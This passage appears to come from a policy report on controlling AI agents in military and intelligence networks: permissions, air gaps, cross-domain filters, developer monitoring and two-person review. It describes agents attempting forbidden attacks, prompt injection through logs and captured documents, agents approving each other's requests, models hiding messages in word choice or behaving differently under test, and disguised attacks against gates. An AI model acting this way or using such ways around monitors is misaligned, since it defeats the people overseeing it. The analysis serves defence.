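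In the agencies' second example, a company lets an agent handle purchasing. The agent can use the finance system, email and contract files, and the company reviewed these permissions only once, when it installed the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the purchasing agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, these actions look like a trusted agent's usual work, so investigators may take longer to notice them.

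One remedy is to let an agent do only what both it and the person asking are permitted to do. If a junior sailor asks the naval repair agent to delete firewall logs, the gate blocks the request because the sailor isn't permitted to delete them. This doesn't stop prompt injection when the user is an administrator. If the agent followed a malicious line in a log file, the gate would check the action against the administrator's permissions and let it through.

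Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend keeping two records. One traces who gave the agent its authority, and the other traces where the text behind each proposed action came from. The gate would allow an action only if both records supported it. It could let an administrator's request to delete logs through but would block the same instruction if it came from an error message. Keeping the second record requires label tracking like that in FIDES, which is still imprecise once text has passed through a language model.

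### Permitted steps that add up to harm

An AI agent can cause harm even when no attacker is involved. In August 2026 ABC News reported on an AI assistant that booked gym classes for a user in Australia. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The user got what they had asked for, but had never approved these steps. The booking system evidently allowed them, so a check on the assistant's technical permissions alone would have missed them.

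The danger is greater with several agents. Suppose the naval repair agent is allowed to write maintenance tickets, and a second agent reads those tickets and grants temporary administrator rights when a repair requires them. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let the repair agent obtain administrator rights by writing a convincing ticket.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that permission reviews miss such combinations because they look at each agent separately. It proposes measuring what an agent could bring about through other agents as well as what it can do directly.

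His method starts by measuring the distance between two actions within an organization as F × 2^−(2D+1). D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains the resources both actions use, counting the whole organization as zero. F rises from 1 to 2 with the sensitivity of those resources. At the lowest sensitivity, two actions score 0.125 if they fall within the same top-level department and 0.5 if they share no unit smaller than the whole organization.

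The method then links two agents if one can write something the other reads, or if they can message each other. A link counts only if the largest distance between the agents' relevant actions reaches a threshold that the organization sets. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes the actions of every agent it can reach through these links. On this measure, the repair agent's autonomy would include granting administrator rights if the link met the threshold. A reviewer could then require a person to approve each grant.

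Parisel presents the theory as an addition to least privilege for use in system design. It identifies influence that could happen, and he supports it with a worked example, not a trial in a real organization. The results depend heavily on the threshold. If it is too low, hundreds of agents that share a network drive will all appear to influence one another, and if it is too high, the analysis could miss the ticket problem.

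### A personal agent on NIPRNet

The alleged case of the Accenture contractor's coding agent on NIPRNet involved much simpler failures. WIRED reported it on 29 October 2026, relying on unnamed sources, and Constantin (2026) summarizes the report in *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*.

Several intelligence agencies use the Pentagon system involved, which holds controlled unclassified information. According to the sources, the contractor gave a personal Claude Code agent their own login credentials to write code and set up cloud servers. This gave the agent administrative access and let it avoid the normal login controls. The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* reports that the agent ran for two months before anyone identified it and closed the gap.

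The agent needed the internet for its work. It appears to have sent passwords and a network map to a website that the US standards agency NIST had already flagged as high-risk. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* calls the leak of credentials confirmed, but Constantin and The Vanguard USA say only that it appears to have happened.

Accenture rejects the allegations, citing an independent investigation, and says it met all its legal and contractual obligations. It has not named the investigators. IBTimes UK notes that it also hasn't said whether it denies that the agent was connected or that any data left the network. The Pentagon declined to discuss its systems. WIRED's sources say Accenture initially failed to report the incident to the government, but it isn't publicly known whether the 72-hour reporting rule applied. Nothing suggests that anyone entered a classified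 network.

If the sources are right, the agent could do everything the contractor could, regardless of what the task required. It also had no identity of its own, so a gate that recognized only the contractor's login would have applied the contractor's permissions, and the agent's actions would have been logged as the contractor's. A separate account for the agent, with access to only one code library and a short list of approved websites, would have let it write code but blocked the upload.

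Such an account protects nothing if staff can still lend an agent their own login. The agency has to make that difficult, for instance by requiring a physical card for each sensitive action. It also has to provide an approved agent that is good enough for the job, or contractors with deadlines will still have a reason to bring their own.

### What six agencies from five countries recommend

CISA, the US civilian cyber security agency, announced the joint guidance on agents on 1 May 2026 (CISA 2026). The guidance's co-authors include the NSA and cyber security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

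The agencies want every agent to have its own cryptographic identity, so that it can't pass as a person or another agent. A central service should check each request while the agent is running. The agent should receive temporary credentials for high-impact actions and use them only for those actions. It should not be able to change its own privileges or write to the logs that record its work. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, and any request to delete logs should require it.

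Those measures would address most of the failures alleged in the NIPRNet case. But the guidance also says, much more bluntly, that organizations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. This largely avoids the problem of unknown tasks, since the agencies see agents as suited to repetitive, well-defined work, where somebody can list the necessary permissions in advance.

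The advice isn't binding, and parts of the US military are already doing something more ambitious. Army Cyber Command, which is in the same department as the NSA, is building agents to defend and attack computer networks, and that work is hard to describe as low-risk.

### What should earn an agent more access?

Army Cyber Command started a team called Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with nearly a dozen people. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the team began with a handful of jobs for agents, such as exploitation analyst and data engineer. By October, the task force had planned an entire Cyber Protection Team (a unit that defends military networks) made up of agents.

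The agents first work in a sandbox. People check what they do, retrain them and gradually let them operate on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said it treats each agent "just like a human operator" and reduces the guardrails over time. So far, he said, none of the agents had strayed.

Starting small is sensible and follows the guidance, which recommends increasing an agent's independence in stages. In July the Australian Signals Directorate repeated that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance mature. But neither Eubank's public remarks nor the guidance gives a measurable standard for deciding when to grant an agent its next permission.

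A clean record does not rule out a low rate of misconduct. If an agent completes 300 independent, typical tasks without misconduct, we can be 95% confident only that its rate of misconduct is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 clean tasks. In AISI's hacking challenges, Mythos 5.1 attempted forbidden attacks in 0.3% of runs. An agent with that rate would have about a 40% chance of completing 300 tasks without an incident.

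The record also covers only the permissions the agent had at the time. An agent that has read logs without error for six months has shown little about how it would behave if it could delete them. Before granting each new permission, the command could let the agent use it in a copy of the network. Testers could then plant malicious instructions, make some tasks impossible by permitted means, and leave credentials the agent is not authorized to use where it can find them. They would also need to estimate how often their monitoring misses misconduct, because finding none is weak evidence if the monitoring could not have detected it.

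A few hundred tasks completed without incident and one round of adversarial testing might be enough to grant a permission such as restarting a server, where mistakes are easy to reverse. Deleting data or attacking another network should require much stronger evidence, and some actions should probably need a person's approval indefinitely. The command should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw a permission, because an agent will be harder to restrict after a near miss once it has become useful.

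The comparison with a human operator no longer holds when an agency updates or replaces the model. If the models that replaced Claude in the Pentagon's classified work inherited its permissions, they received access that was not based on their own tests.

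## What does an air gap stop, and what still crosses it?

An air gap is a less precise control than a list of permissions, but it is stronger in one way, because no model, however capable it is and whoever controls it, can send a file over a connection that doesn't exist. The gap protects only the edge of a network, though, and a model would be useless if nothing could cross that edge.

### The edge of the network and the inside

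An air gap works best against outsiders. A hijacker on the internet can't send the model an instruction, read its answer and adjust the next attempt. A thief abroad can't copy the model's weights, or the secrets it reads, over a network link.

The gap also keeps the model away from other people's computers. On an air-gapped network, Mythos 5 could not have reached the stranger's software project it attacked in AISI's July 2026 tests. The OpenAI models that got into Hugging Face's systems in another test could not have done so either, because there would have been no outside link for them to find.

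An air gap does not prevent harm inside the network. SIPRNet and JWICS are large, so a model on either could affect many people and machines without crossing any boundary. Suppose an agent that keeps maintenance records on a classified network deletes a note about a cracked part, and a mechanic then clears the aircraft to fly. No data has left the network. The gap would not prevent the deletion, whether it was a mistake, the result of a planted instruction or deliberate sabotage.

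Bad advice easily crosses an air gap because people read it and act on it. If a model's morning summary plays down a warning, the commander who reads it may leave a ship in danger. Claude's early classified work was mostly summaries, so it carried this kind of risk.

### Lampson's bill

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a general version of this difficulty. A customer runs a program that someone else wrote and wants to be sure it can't pass the customer's data to the program's owner. The operating system can block the program from saving the data in a file the owner can open or sending the owner a message. But the owner has to get a copy of the bill, and the program could encode data in the amounts it charges.

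A strict format for bills would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Eliminating the leak is harder, because the program could also vary its speed in a pattern that another program on the same machine can detect. Lampson called this a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended to carry information.

Lampson considered a rule of total isolation, which would bar the program from calling any other, and rejected it as "quite impractical". The customer could instead dictate everything in the bill, or accept some leakage and limit its rate. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that controlling files and bills takes few resources, while closing covert channels slows the computer unreasonably.

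An AI model behind an air gap is like Lampson's program, except that it must send out its whole product, not just a bill. A customer can work out from a price list what the bill should be, but an agency asks for an intelligence report because it can't work out the contents itself.

If a model writing a memo can choose between two equally natural wordings in 100 places, it can hide 100 bits. That is enough to give two positions anywhere on Earth to within about a metre. The hidden message matters only if someone outside the air gap knows the code. The memo's plain meaning is the greater danger because every reader receives it.

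Lampson observed that a leak usually leaves no trace, while a customer who gets wrong results at least has them as evidence. Wrong results are weaker evidence in intelligence work. If a model predicts that an enemy brigade will stay where it is and the brigade moves, the prediction might have been careless, slanted or a reasonable guess that turned out wrong.

### What has to cross

The model itself has to cross the air gap, because developers train frontier models outside classified networks. Its weights arrive as a very large file. A digital fingerprint can confirm that this is the same file that evaluators tested, but it can't show how the model will behave. Any bias or hidden tendency from training comes in with the weights.

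Data has to come in too, and intelligence agencies deliberately collect text that their enemies wrote, such as intercepted emails and captured documents. An enemy who expects to be read could plant an instruction for the model in that material. The enemy would get no reply to show whether the instruction had worked, but an instruction to ignore reports about a certain port, for example, could succeed without anything leaving the network.

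Software often moves from a less secure network to a more secure one. Programmers can write and test it on an unclassified network, where they have public code libraries and the latest tools, then transfer it to a classified one. IBTimes UK reported that Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, warned that malicious code could behave normally on the unclassified network and differently after the move. He was commenting on the alleged NIPRNet case, in which no code is known to have reached a classified network.

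Passing a test on the lower network is therefore weak evidence, because the code may be able to detect which network it is on. It is safer for reviewers to read the source code and then build the program from it inside the classified network. But coding agents can produce a lot of code to review. If they write 50,000 lines a week and a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, each week's code takes 125 hours to review, which is full-time work for about three people.

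Finally, the model's output has to leave the isolated network. Some of it leaves as messages to other networks, but people carry much of it out in memory, to use in an order to a ship or a briefing to a minister, and no device inspects what they pass on.

### The guarded door

Agencies move data between networks of different classification levels through cross-domain devices, which inspect each item and either pass it or block it. An industry executive quoted in Federal News Network's *Defense, intel agencies look to “raise the bar” on cybersecurity* called the technology a "tollgate". A network with such a device is not strictly air-gapped, because the device connects it to another network. The device's own software could also have flaws.

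The NSA sets standards for designing, monitoring and filtering with cross-domain devices, under a strategy described in its *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. The office of that name also runs the government's security tests for the devices, according to slides from CSIAC (2024), a Pentagon-sponsored information centre. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR* (2021) describes a design that can inspect and clean data moving in both directions between several networks at once.

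Each pair of networks can have its own rules. *Shedding Light on Cross Domain Solutions* gives the example of a link that carries only fixed-length messages, and only from top secret down to secret. This is much like Lampson's restricted bill, because the sender has few ways to vary the message.

*Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*, from Owl Cyber Defense, which sells these devices, distinguishes filters for fixed formats from filters for unstructured content. A ship's position report is easy to filter because it might contain only a ship number, a latitude, a longitude, a speed and a time. The device can check that the latitude is between −90 and 90 degrees, that a ship could travel at that speed and that the message contains nothing else. It can then write a new message containing only those five values. A false position would still get through if it looked plausible.

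Free text is much harder to inspect. A filter can search for classification markings and forbidden words and strip hidden data from a document, but it can't reliably tell whether "our friend at the port has gone quiet" exposes an informant. Nor can it reliably tell whether a model will treat a sentence in a captured letter as an instruction. An AI reviewer would understand more of the text than a word filter, but a planted instruction could hijack the reviewer too.

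Code is harder still to check. Scanners can recognize known malicious software, but mathematicians proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can work out what every possible program will do. Model weights are long lists of numbers in a regular format, so they can pass every format check, but nobody can tell from the format how the model behaves.

An agency can reduce the problem by restricting an AI's output to a fixed form wherever the work allows. An agent that orders spare parts needs to send only a part number, a quantity and a date. An intelligence assessment would lose most of its value in such a form, so a person has to read it before it leaves the network.

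### Two programs that people carried in

In 2008 a malicious program called Agent.btz spread through the US military's classified and unclassified networks. William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, disclosed two years later that it had come from a flash drive that someone plugged into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The air gap stopped copies of the program on the classified networks from communicating directly with its makers, but it isn't publicly known whether any classified files got out. The Pentagon responded by banning flash drives, but in early 2010 Chelsea Manning used CDs to take classified files out.

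Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant even though the plant's control systems had no internet connection. Researchers traced early infections to Iranian companies that worked with industrial equipment, so a contractor probably carried the program in during ordinary work. Press reports attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither country has publicly acknowledged it.

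Stuxnet did not need to contact anyone outside to do its damage, because its makers had built its purpose into it. A misaligned model would not need outside contact either, but its developers, unlike Stuxnet's makers, may not know about the harmful tendency.

Both programs got in because people on isolated networks still had to move files and maintain equipment. AI adds to those transfers. A centrifuge controller can run the same software for years, but an agency that wants current AI has to bring in a new model every few months. Each delivery could bring in something harmful, but skipping one leaves the old model's faults in place.

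### A developer on the other side

A developer can monitor its commercial models for misuse, correct faults and withdraw a model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, after the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to them. The company said it would "abruptly disable" the models for all users, according to a Reuters report reposted in West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026).

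Anthropic can't see what Pentagon staff ask Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, and it can't alter the model or shut it down. Software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the software can't intervene. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets these out as facts the government did not dispute. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) adds that the company can influence the model only before the Pentagon puts it to use.

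Anthropic also can't quickly correct a model on a classified network. It can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model, which cloud companies and the Pentagon then test before it replaces the old one. Mythos 5.1 attempted far fewer forbidden attacks than Mythos 5 in AISI's challenges, but a classified network would keep running the older model, with its tendencies, until the newer one had been through every test and approval. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that installing even Microsoft Office on such a network "takes months and months and months".

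One advantage of fixed weights is that the model can't get worse by itself, so evaluators' results continue to describe the same model. New instructions or data can still change what it does.

A classified network doesn't have to shut the developer out this completely. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud service for classified work in which OpenAI runs the safety software and updates its classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses). Engineers and safety researchers with clearances are also involved. OpenAI published this account to defend a contested deal and did not explain who would see an alert or how quickly an update could reach the classified side. Still, the arrangement suggests that both the contract and the air gap contribute to the loss of developer monitoring.

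### Why the Pentagon wants the developer out

Soldiers could die if a company switched off a system they were using. In the memo that justified the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, Emil Michael argued that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The presidential memorandum NSPM-11, published as the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), addresses this worry with a general rule. It requires that no company be able to disable a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

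The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. The June withdrawal of Mythos supports this argument. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems when they lost access. The US government ordered the restriction, but an ally in the middle of a repair would have had the same problem whoever gave the order.

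By August 2026 the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model, and its remaining concern was what the company might do before delivery. In September a federal appeals court accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorized, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also raised the possibility that overly constrained models would shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

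An air gap can't settle that concern, because whatever Anthropic trained into Claude is already in the model when it is installed. The same is true of every other supplier's model, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Shutting the developer out stops it from interfering later, but also stops it from helping if the model has an unintended fault.

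### Who would notice?

The air gap separates the people who know how a model was made from the people who can see what it is doing. Anthropic has Claude's training records and has seen how its models fail for commercial customers, while Pentagon staff have the classified prompts and answers. An investigator needs both kinds of information, as AISI found when it had complete logs of Mythos 5's attacks but not the training records that might have explained them.

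People who worked with Claude for months learned its ordinary faults by trial and error, including which prompts went badly and which answers needed a second look. Kahn warned that when the model is replaced, they may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Users also learn only from mistakes they can see, so if a model leaves one important report in a thousand out of its summaries, people who read only the summaries won't notice.

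The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each model before use by comparing its answers to realistic prompts with earlier results and human answers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed that the government's record did not explain why such tests would miss hidden biases. One possible reason is that a model may recognize the test and behave differently, which makes testing before deployment a poor substitute for monitoring the model in use.

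NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it when necessary. On an air-gapped system, the government has to do this itself unless it gives the developer access. The White House ordered officials to submit standard testing methods within 120 days and to begin creating a reserve of outside AI experts. Those experts could help, but they would need clearances, access to the logs and enough knowledge of the particular model to recognize unusual behaviour.

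The case for excluding developers is mainly about control, but a developer can help monitor a model without controlling it. Cleared engineers could read the logs under government supervision, while only officials could change the model or turn it off. This seems better than excluding the developer entirely, but the engineers would learn about secret operations and might object to them. The Pentagon has already complained that Anthropic's leaders questioned its use of Claude in one operation.

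The agency could also get the developer's help without revealing any secrets, because both have copies of the same weights. If a model on JWICS began leaving bad news out of its summaries, staff could write an unclassified example that produced the same fault and send it to the developer. This would work only if someone had noticed the fault by comparing the summaries with the original reports, and if the fault still appeared without the secret details.

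## What becomes of the two-person rule when one of the two is a machine?

Permission rules and air gaps do little to prevent a harmful act that an agent is permitted to perform. The two-person rule exists for such acts, and it works when both parties understand the act, either can stop it, and they are unlikely to both fail on the same occasion.

When one of the two is a machine, the officer may not understand its actions, may be unable to stop them in time, or may make the same mistakes it does. An officer who approves 2,000 lines of an agent's code in one minute has not understood them. An officer alerted only after the agent has deleted files can't stop the deletion. Shared mistakes are harder to see, because two reviewers can look entirely separate and still make the same one, as four groups of airmen did at Minot in 2007.

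### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a bad act with probability p. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². If they tend to miss the same acts, statisticians measure the tendency with a correlation, r, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 for misses that always coincide. Both reviewers then miss the act with probability

p² + r·p(1 − p)

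If each reviewer misses 5% of bad acts (p = 0.05), two independent reviewers both miss one in 400. If the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.6, they both miss about one in 32, and at r = 1 they both miss one in 20, the same as a single reviewer. Once one reviewer has missed an act, the other misses it with probability p + r(1 − p), which is 5% for independent reviewers and 62% at r = 0.6.

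Making reviewers more different can therefore help as much as making them better. Starting from p = 5% and r = 0.6, an agency that trained both reviewers to miss half as many acts would cut their joint misses to about one act in 66. Lowering r to 0.27 without improving either reviewer's skill would achieve almost the same result.

### Two officers who read the same briefing

Suppose two officers must both approve an air strike. They have never met, so a personnel office would consider them independent. But both read the same AI summary, which leaves out a report that a school has moved into the target building, so neither objects.

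A few such omissions are enough to defeat the rule. Suppose the summary hides the decisive fact in 3 of every 100 strikes that the officers should stop, and each officer independently misses about 2% of the rest. Each officer then misses about 5% overall, but both miss about one in 33, which is close to the result for r = 0.6.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, sketch how AI could shape targeting. A system combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. An officer, a commander and a military lawyer then weigh the strike, but all three take the estimate from the same system. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, report that early systems for intelligence and surveillance have already narrowed the options people consider before any human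 review begins, but they don't measure the effect.

US policy may not cover this problem. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires that they be designed to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Annett and Giordano read it as requiring human involvement whenever the military uses AI in operations. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive covers weapons but not software that recommends targets, and they want the Pentagon to amend it. Their narrower reading fits the directive's subject better.

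An agency can restore some independence by giving one of the two officers the underlying reports, selected without the AI's help, before that officer sees the summary. This takes longer, and agencies usually adopt AI to save time.

### A person and a model

A person and a model might be a better pair than two models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a human reviewer's misses should overlap less with an AI's than a second AI's would, because people and models learn from different material in different ways. It cites, among other evidence, deliberately altered inputs that reliably fool software classifiers but affect human observers only under severe time limits, and much less even then. People who read the same textbooks also make similar mistakes, so the difference is one of degree.

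People and models may, however, share biases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the biases of AI models with those of human forecasters on topics such as technology and economics. The human pattern already closely resembled the models' pattern before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that the models had absorbed human biases from their training data. The comparison covers only five topics, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason not to assume that people will catch every error a model makes.

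Independence also requires the person to form their own judgement. Automation bias, or over-reliance on machines, makes this harder. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, cadets then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which could be wrong, and could change their answer. The cadets were compared with 702 young people with some university education from an earlier survey in nine countries.

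In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, though these percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the figures were about 8% and 18%. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested.

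Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct AI advice, cadets in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. The results don't show whether participants distrusted the AI or were confident in their first answers, but they suggest that military training reduced only the error of accepting wrong advice.

If the cadets' behaviour carried over to approvals, a person and an AI would make a fairly good pair. Suppose each would miss 5% of bad acts alone, and the person gives in to a wrong AI 8% of the time, as the cadets did. The pair would miss about one bad act in 155. If the person gave in 18% of the time, as the public did, the pair would miss about one in 90.

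Real approvals are likely to go worse than this. Participants committed themselves to an answer before they saw the advice, but an officer approving an AI's proposal usually sees the proposal first. The cadets were also fresh and made only ten judgements each. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more automation-bias errors when the system is consistently accurate. An officer who has approved a thousand good proposals in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. The experiment also did not cover errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm.

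### Two copies of one model, or two different models

An agency that can't spare a person for every approval may use a second model. The cheapest choice is another copy of the model that proposed the action, which is close to having no second reviewer. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models approve or reject items with known answers, such as computer programs with and without a planted fault. When they ran the same model several times with some randomness in its answers, the median correlation between runs was 1.00. A majority vote among three runs barely reduced the cost of errors.

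Copies do better at open-ended review, where they have to search for faults. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that one model had written. Two fresh copies of that model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one copy and a strong model from another developer found 56.7%. Two reviews by the outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap outside model was no better than a copy. Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors, so the 5% in these calculations looks optimistic.

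Models from different developers make more similar mistakes than their separate origins suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% on legal questions.

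These percentages measure how often wrong models agree, rather than r, which Kohli (2026) measured directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. Human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges across three sets of questions, though mistakes that most people shared counted as correct answers.

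Other measurements of r are somewhat lower. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives an average of 0.24 between different models, and 0.36 to 0.39 between two models that differed only in the random starting point of their training. Li and Hai found 0.60 for bad items across model families, but this is the correlation between underlying scores, not between misses. At a miss rate of 5%, it corresponds to an r of roughly 0.27. Spiro found 0.77 among three older models forecasting real events, which probably overstates the problem because an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecast wrong in the same direction.

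| Reviewers | Correlation of their misses | Bad acts that both miss, if each alone misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Two officers with one AI briefing | About 0.6 in the invented example | 1 in 33 |
| A person and a model | Not measured directly | 1 in 155 to 1 in 90, using Kahn and colleagues' rates |
| Two copies of one model | Close to 1 in Li and Hai's repeated runs | About 1 in 20 |
| Two different models | 0.24 to 0.39 | 1 in 72 to 1 in 48 |

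The table assumes that correlations from quiz-like tasks, on which models often fail, also hold for reviewers that miss only 5% of bad acts. Nobody has shown that they do. The studies also measured only honest mistakes, but a copy that shares a hidden goal with the model it reviews might recognize a harmful act and approve it anyway.

Better models may not solve the problem, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. If two models each miss 3% of bad acts and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both would miss the same act slightly more often than two models that each miss 5% with a correlation of 0.3.

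An agency can still choose a second model that is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well a compression program could exploit shared patterns in their raw text. Pairs with the least shared structure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as pairs with the most. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers barely predicted this agreement. Even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

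How an agency combines the reviews also matters. On the Colombian questions, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model. Voting discarded the lone correct answer, whereas under the two-person rule one objection is enough to stop the act. An agency with several AI reviewers should therefore send any single objection to a person and not let the other reviewers outvote it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding AI judges with shared blind spots can make a wrong answer more likely to pass. It also recommends remeasuring the judges' error rates whenever the model they check changes.

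Reviewers should reach their decisions before they see each other's. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a public experiment in which agents from several companies organized an event together. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude model looking for the list created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The mistake spread through the agents' shared files and chat room, although they came from different developers.

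### Agents that approve each other's requests

Separation of duties assumes that one party requests an action and a different party approves it. This assumption can fail with AI agents. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) quotes a vendor's analysis that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other", which people can't do.

Suppose an agent at an air base prepares fuel orders and a second agent approves them. The second agent is busy, so it passes the check to a helper agent. The helper asks the ordering agent whether the base needs the fuel, is told that it does, and approves the order. An order can then go through on the ordering agent's judgement alone, without any agent intending this, even though the log shows a request, a review and an approval under three different names.

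An attacker can exploit the same weakness to create a confused deputy. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, an agent that is only supposed to summarize invoices finds a planted payment request in the inbox and passes it to a finance agent. The first agent doesn't mention that its task was only to read, so the finance agent pays, using its own valid credentials.

Reid and colleagues recommend never treating a message from another agent as proof of permission. An agency should go further and disregard an approval if the same agent started both it and the request, or supplied the only evidence for both.

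### Planner, gate, executor and auditor

Jing's experiment, published in September 2026, is the most detailed test so far of separation of duties for an AI agent. It divides the work among four roles. The agent is the planner and drafts an action. A policy gate with 17 rules allows the action, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor runs an approved action only after checking that the approval covers that exact action and hasn't been used before. An auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The agent can't alter the gate, its rules or the log.

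Jing assumed that the agent itself was the attacker and wrote 313 test cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate breakdowns such as a missing rule file. The main measure of security was how many disguised attacks succeeded out of the 117 that could have run.

With no controls, 98.3% of those attacks succeeded. A simple gate cut the success rate to 43.6%, the full four-role design cut it to 30.8%, and adding a sandbox cut it to 7.7%. Separating the roles therefore stopped most attacks, and the sandbox stopped three quarters of the rest. In a separate trial with 88 pairs of runs, 45 attacks succeeded only without the sandbox, and none succeeded only with it.

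The complete system refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. The sandbox caused all six refusals because it let the agent write to fewer places than the gate's rules did. Giving both the same write permissions might prevent many of these refusals.

Jing also tested instructions alone. Three models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, were told to seek approval before any dangerous action and then judged 150 cases five times each. They let through 78.1% of the dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones. A model's five answers to the same case all agreed only about 50% to 70% of the time.

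When the gate or a model asked for a person's approval, Jing counted the approval as given, because the agent might be answering its own request. In the actual design, an unanswered request counts as refused. This strict scoring makes a cautious model look worse than it would if a careful person were answering, but it is a fair test for an agency in which agents can approve one another.

The 7.7% is less certain than it looks because it came from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 suitable attacks against the real sandbox, five succeeded (7.6%). But the simulation had predicted that a different five would succeed, so the close match is partly luck. One of the attacks that succeeded in the real sandbox deleted a file outside the agent's permitted area.

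Jing worked alone, designed both the defence and the attacks, and tested them on a single Windows computer. The experiment left out collusion between agents, hidden channels and tampering with supplied software. It also did not measure how easily an agent could persuade a person to grant it wider access.

The gate in this experiment does only part of a second person's job. An agent can't persuade it, but it doesn't account for why the agent is acting. A rule about files treats deleting an old log to free up space the same as deleting it to hide evidence. An agency can use a gate to stop acts that are always wrong, but it still needs a person to judge acts that could be right or wrong depending on their purpose.

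### Approvals that count

Burak Oktenli, in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, proposes three ways to make a commander's approval binding on an autonomous system.

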